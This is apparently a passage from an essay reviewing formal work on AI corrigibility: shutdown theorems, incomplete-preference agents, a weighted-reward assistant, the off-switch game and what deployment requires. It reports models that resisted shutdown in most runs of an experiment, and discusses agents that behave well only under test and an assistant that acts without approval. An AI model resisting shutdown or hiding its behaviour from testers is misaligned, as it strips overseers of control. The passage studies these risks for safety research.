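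The evidence from current AI is limited. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 found ways to keep answering in 88% to 95% of runs. When the instructions told the models to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by telling them exactly how to comply. Thorstad points out that the task involved no serious harm. That also makes the models' compliance weak evidence about what a more powerful agent would do with more at stake.

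### Preferences that leave some outcomes unranked

Thornley's own solution is to drop the assumption that preferences are complete. In Thornley (2025), *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, the agent has preferences between runs of the same length but none between runs of different lengths, meaning that it chooses between those at random. Improving one of the runs doesn't change this, whereas it would break an ordinary tie.

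People have gaps like this on a smaller scale. Someone may have no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, or between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet prefer mint with chips to plain mint. No assignment of numbers to the three flavours can represent these preferences, but a person can easily make choices that follow them.

Suppose an agent cares only about making paperclips. It can allow shutdown, or it can use the effort of making one paperclip to make an early shutdown less likely.

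| | Chance of early shutdown | Paperclips if early | Chance of late shutdown | Paperclips if late | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 90% | 1 | 10% | 3 | 1.2 |
| Resist | 10% | 0 | 90% | 2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises the average number of paperclips will resist shutdown. Thornley's agent ignores the chances of early and late shutdown and compares the options separately for each. Allowing shutdown gives 1 paperclip instead of 0 if shutdown comes early, and 3 instead of 2 if it comes late, so the agent allows it. The proposal is attractive because the agent does this even though its goal is useless to people.

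Thornley's proof needs two further premises. The first is that competent agents won't sacrifice anything to shift probability between outcomes when they have no preference among them, just as a customer with no favourite flavour wouldn't bribe the seller to rig a wheel that picks one. The second is that resisting requires some sacrifice.

One objection is that an agent with such gaps is easy to exploit. Someone holding mint with chips might swap it for pistachio, then swap that for plain mint, which they like less than what they started with. A clever agent might fill in its missing preferences to protect itself. Thornley replies that it could instead make a plan that avoids the bad sequence of trades and stick to it. Some philosophers call this irrational, because the agent's choice then depends on what it turned down earlier. Thornley thinks it is enough that people can train agents to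 do it.

Another objection is that comparing options at each length can lead to foolish choices. Suppose a shady character offers to protect your car for ten dollars. Whether you return to find the windscreen intact or smashed, you will wish you hadn't paid. But you should pay, because paying makes a smashed windscreen much less likely. Thornley answers that you prefer an intact windscreen to keeping ten dollars, while his agent has no corresponding preference for a longer run.

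This answer defends the agent's consistency but also shows that the agent gives up some performance, a loss Thorstad calls a safety tax. Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents of this kind to collect coins on small grids, where an agent could lengthen the game by stepping on a button. Suppose a short game offers one coin and a long game offers a hundred. An ordinary agent always lengthens the game and gets a hundred, while a neutral agent chooses each length half the time and averages 50.5. The loss grows without limit as the long game offers more coins, so a neutral agent sometimes isn't competent enough to meet the requirement. Whether it still counts as a solution depends on how much competence people are willing to give up.

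### An assistant that always asks first

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) takes a different approach and makes obedience worth more than everything else. It starts with a no-go theorem about agents that maximise a single reward. No single reward makes such an agent corrigible in all settings where it can switch itself off, rewrite its reward to a higher constant, and earn reward in states that people consider catastrophic.

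Nayebi then describes an assistant rewarded for five things, in order of weight: waiting for approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. In a one-round game, the assistant can act, shut itself off, or propose an action and wait for a human to approve it or switch the assistant off.

Suppose the weights are 10, 5, 4, 3 and 1, and the task is worth between −1 and 1. The reward with weight 10 is +1 for waiting and −1 for acting without approval, so it favours waiting by 20 points. The other four rewards can favour acting by at most 5, 8, 3 and 2 points, or 18 in total. The assistant therefore always waits, however valuable the task is and however unreliable the human is.

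The weighted total of Nayebi's separate rewards is still a single number, so separating them can't be what gets around the no-go theorem, contrary to Nayebi's account. The assistant is rewarded for the act of deferring, and the one-round game includes no move that rewrites the reward.

Nayebi extends the guarantee to many rounds and to assistants that learn the five rewards imperfectly, but the assumptions of this theorem are very restrictive. Let γ be the discount factor, the weight of a reward in the next round compared with the same reward now. Let M be the bound the theorem uses for the total reward in one round. The theorem requires several safety margins, each measuring how far one safety reward outweighs those below it, to exceed

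2Mγ / (1 − γ).

One of these margins is smaller than the fourth weight, and M is more than four times that weight. So γ/(1 − γ) must be less than 1/8, and γ less than 1/9. The theorem therefore covers only assistants that value a reward in the next round at less than a ninth of the same reward now. Over ten rounds, its bound on the chance of failure also multiplies the learning errors, relative to the margins, by more than 400 million.

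Thornley found a trade-off between patience and control. A patient assistant might act without approval once if that secured rewards in many later rounds. Nayebi handles this by assuming in the proof that later rounds hardly count.

Holtman (2019) had already proved in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* that a different design, which puts a safety layer around an agent, works in a large set of "non-hostile universes". In hostile universes, other forces may be strong enough to break the layer.

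### A robot that books without asking

Russell's preferred machines, which are uncertain about what people want, would defer for another reason. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues, models a robot that can act, do nothing, or propose an action to a human who may reject it. If the human always approves good actions and rejects bad ones, the robot never does worse on average by deferring.

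In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) examines how much this result assumes. In one example, Rob, an AI assistant, is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob believes that its value to Alice is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average. Asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, because there is a 90% chance that Alice will approve, and the hotel is then worth 45 on average.

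Now suppose that Alice's answer is misleading with probability ε, because of a bad connection or because she misjudges what she wants. Asking is then worth

0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1 × ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε.

This falls below 40 once ε exceeds about 1.2%, and Rob then does better by booking without asking. If Rob were more confident about the hotel, a smaller risk of error would be enough to make asking the worse choice.

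Neth also questions the assumption that AI agents will always value information. The standard proof that free information never hurts applies to agents that maximise expected utility and are certain they will update their beliefs correctly. Correct updating is NP-hard in general, so a realistic agent should allow for mistakes in its own updating. Such an agent may sometimes do best by refusing free information.

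None of this shows that deference is impossible. Nayebi's assistant would ask Alice even if her answers were often wrong, because it gets reward for asking. Neth concludes that uncertainty about human preferences doesn't guarantee deference, and argues that anyone who wants to prove a guarantee faces a dilemma, since strong assumptions may not fit real agents and weak ones may not support an interesting proof.

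### From no known conflict to assurance

These results support different parts of the claim that people can have a safety property. To get from "nobody knows of a conflict" to that claim, someone has to establish four things:

1. **Consistency.** The requirements and the stated assumptions can all hold together.
2. **Existence.** Some member of the class meets the requirements.
3. **Training.** People can produce such a member by training.
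4. **Assurance.** People can tell that they have produced one.

Each of these steps can fail. Perfect monitoring of the vault key is a consistent requirement, but a fixed-depth transformer that answers immediately probably can't meet it. Suitable transformers exist for logs of limited length, but training may not produce them. And a company that has trained a safe system may have no evidence of its safety except test answers that an unsafe system would also give.

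| Result | What it supports | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Thornley's shutdown theorems | None of the four, but they show which conditions a safe agent might have to violate | Usefulness enters only informally |
| Thornley's proof about neutral agents | Consistency and existence | Idealised agents for which resisting has a cost |
| Cullen and colleagues' experiments | Training | Simple agents on small grids |
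| Nayebi's one-round theorem | Consistency and existence | An idealised assistant with exactly the right rewards |
| *The Off-Switch Game* | Consistency and existence | A human whose decisions are always right |
| Neth's examples | None of the four, but they show where the off-switch guarantee fails | Agents that choose by expected utility or a similar rule |

The existence proofs refute the strong claim that corrigibility contradicts itself. They don't show that a large language model could be corrigible, because the agents in the proofs are mathematical objects with preferences or rewards that their designers chose. Training has so far produced neutral agents only in settings far simpler than the ones that worry people.

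The claim that people can confirm an agent has a safety property has the least support. Thornley's proposal requires people to know that an agent lacks preferences about when it shuts down, but a capable agent might act as if it lacks them only in tests. Nayebi proves that no procedure can decide, for every agent that attackers may have altered, whether it will ever violate corrigibility.

Nayebi also states that over a limited number of steps, a randomised method can efficiently decide whether an agent has *any* chance of a violation. This is true only if such methods can efficiently solve every problem in NP. For example, an agent might misbehave only when random signals from its surroundings satisfy a hard logical formula, and the method would then have to determine whether any signals could satisfy it. Random tests can show the weaker result that violations are rare under the tested conditions.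 Building agents from verified parts could avoid some of this difficulty, but nobody has done so for a powerful agent.

### Who owes the argument

Thorstad and Neth place the burden of proof on opposite sides. Thorstad wants people who argue that AI threatens human survival to supply the missing premises before they claim that dangerous agents would be hard to shut down. Neth wants people who promise deferential AI to explain why real agents would satisfy the assumptions of their proofs. Both demands are reasonable because each applies to people making a claim. People who call a safety property impossible should show a conflict or give some other good reason, while those who call it possible should give at least an example. People who can do neither can say that they don't know, which is presumably what van Inwagen would recommend for powerful agents.

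It is reasonable to start a research programme without showing that success is possible, as long as no sound argument rules it out and the possible benefit justifies the cost. Thornley's search for trainable preferences meets this standard, and would have met it before anyone had trained a neutral agent. Closing such a programme on the grounds that its goal is impossible requires much more, including reasons to think that the proof covers every design the researchers might try.

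A company that wants to deploy a powerful agent, by contrast, owes evidence that this particular agent will stop when people tell it to, because if the agent fails, other people bear much of the harm and may be unable to reverse it. It isn't enough for the company to point out that nobody has proved control impossible, or that a corrigible agent exists in a mathematical model.

A result can be good enough for research but not for deployment. In an experiment, an agent that ignored only one shutdown request in a thousand would be encouraging. But if people sent a thousand shutdown requests to deployed copies of that agent, and failures were independent, the chance of at least one being ignored would be about 63%.

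The amount of evidence a company should provide also depends on what the agent could do before someone stopped it. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal paper on AI agents, notes that regulators can limit how a system operates so that the available ways of stopping it remain adequate, as speed limits and braking standards do for vehicles. An agent that drafts letters for a person to send needs a less reliable off switch than one that runs a power grid.
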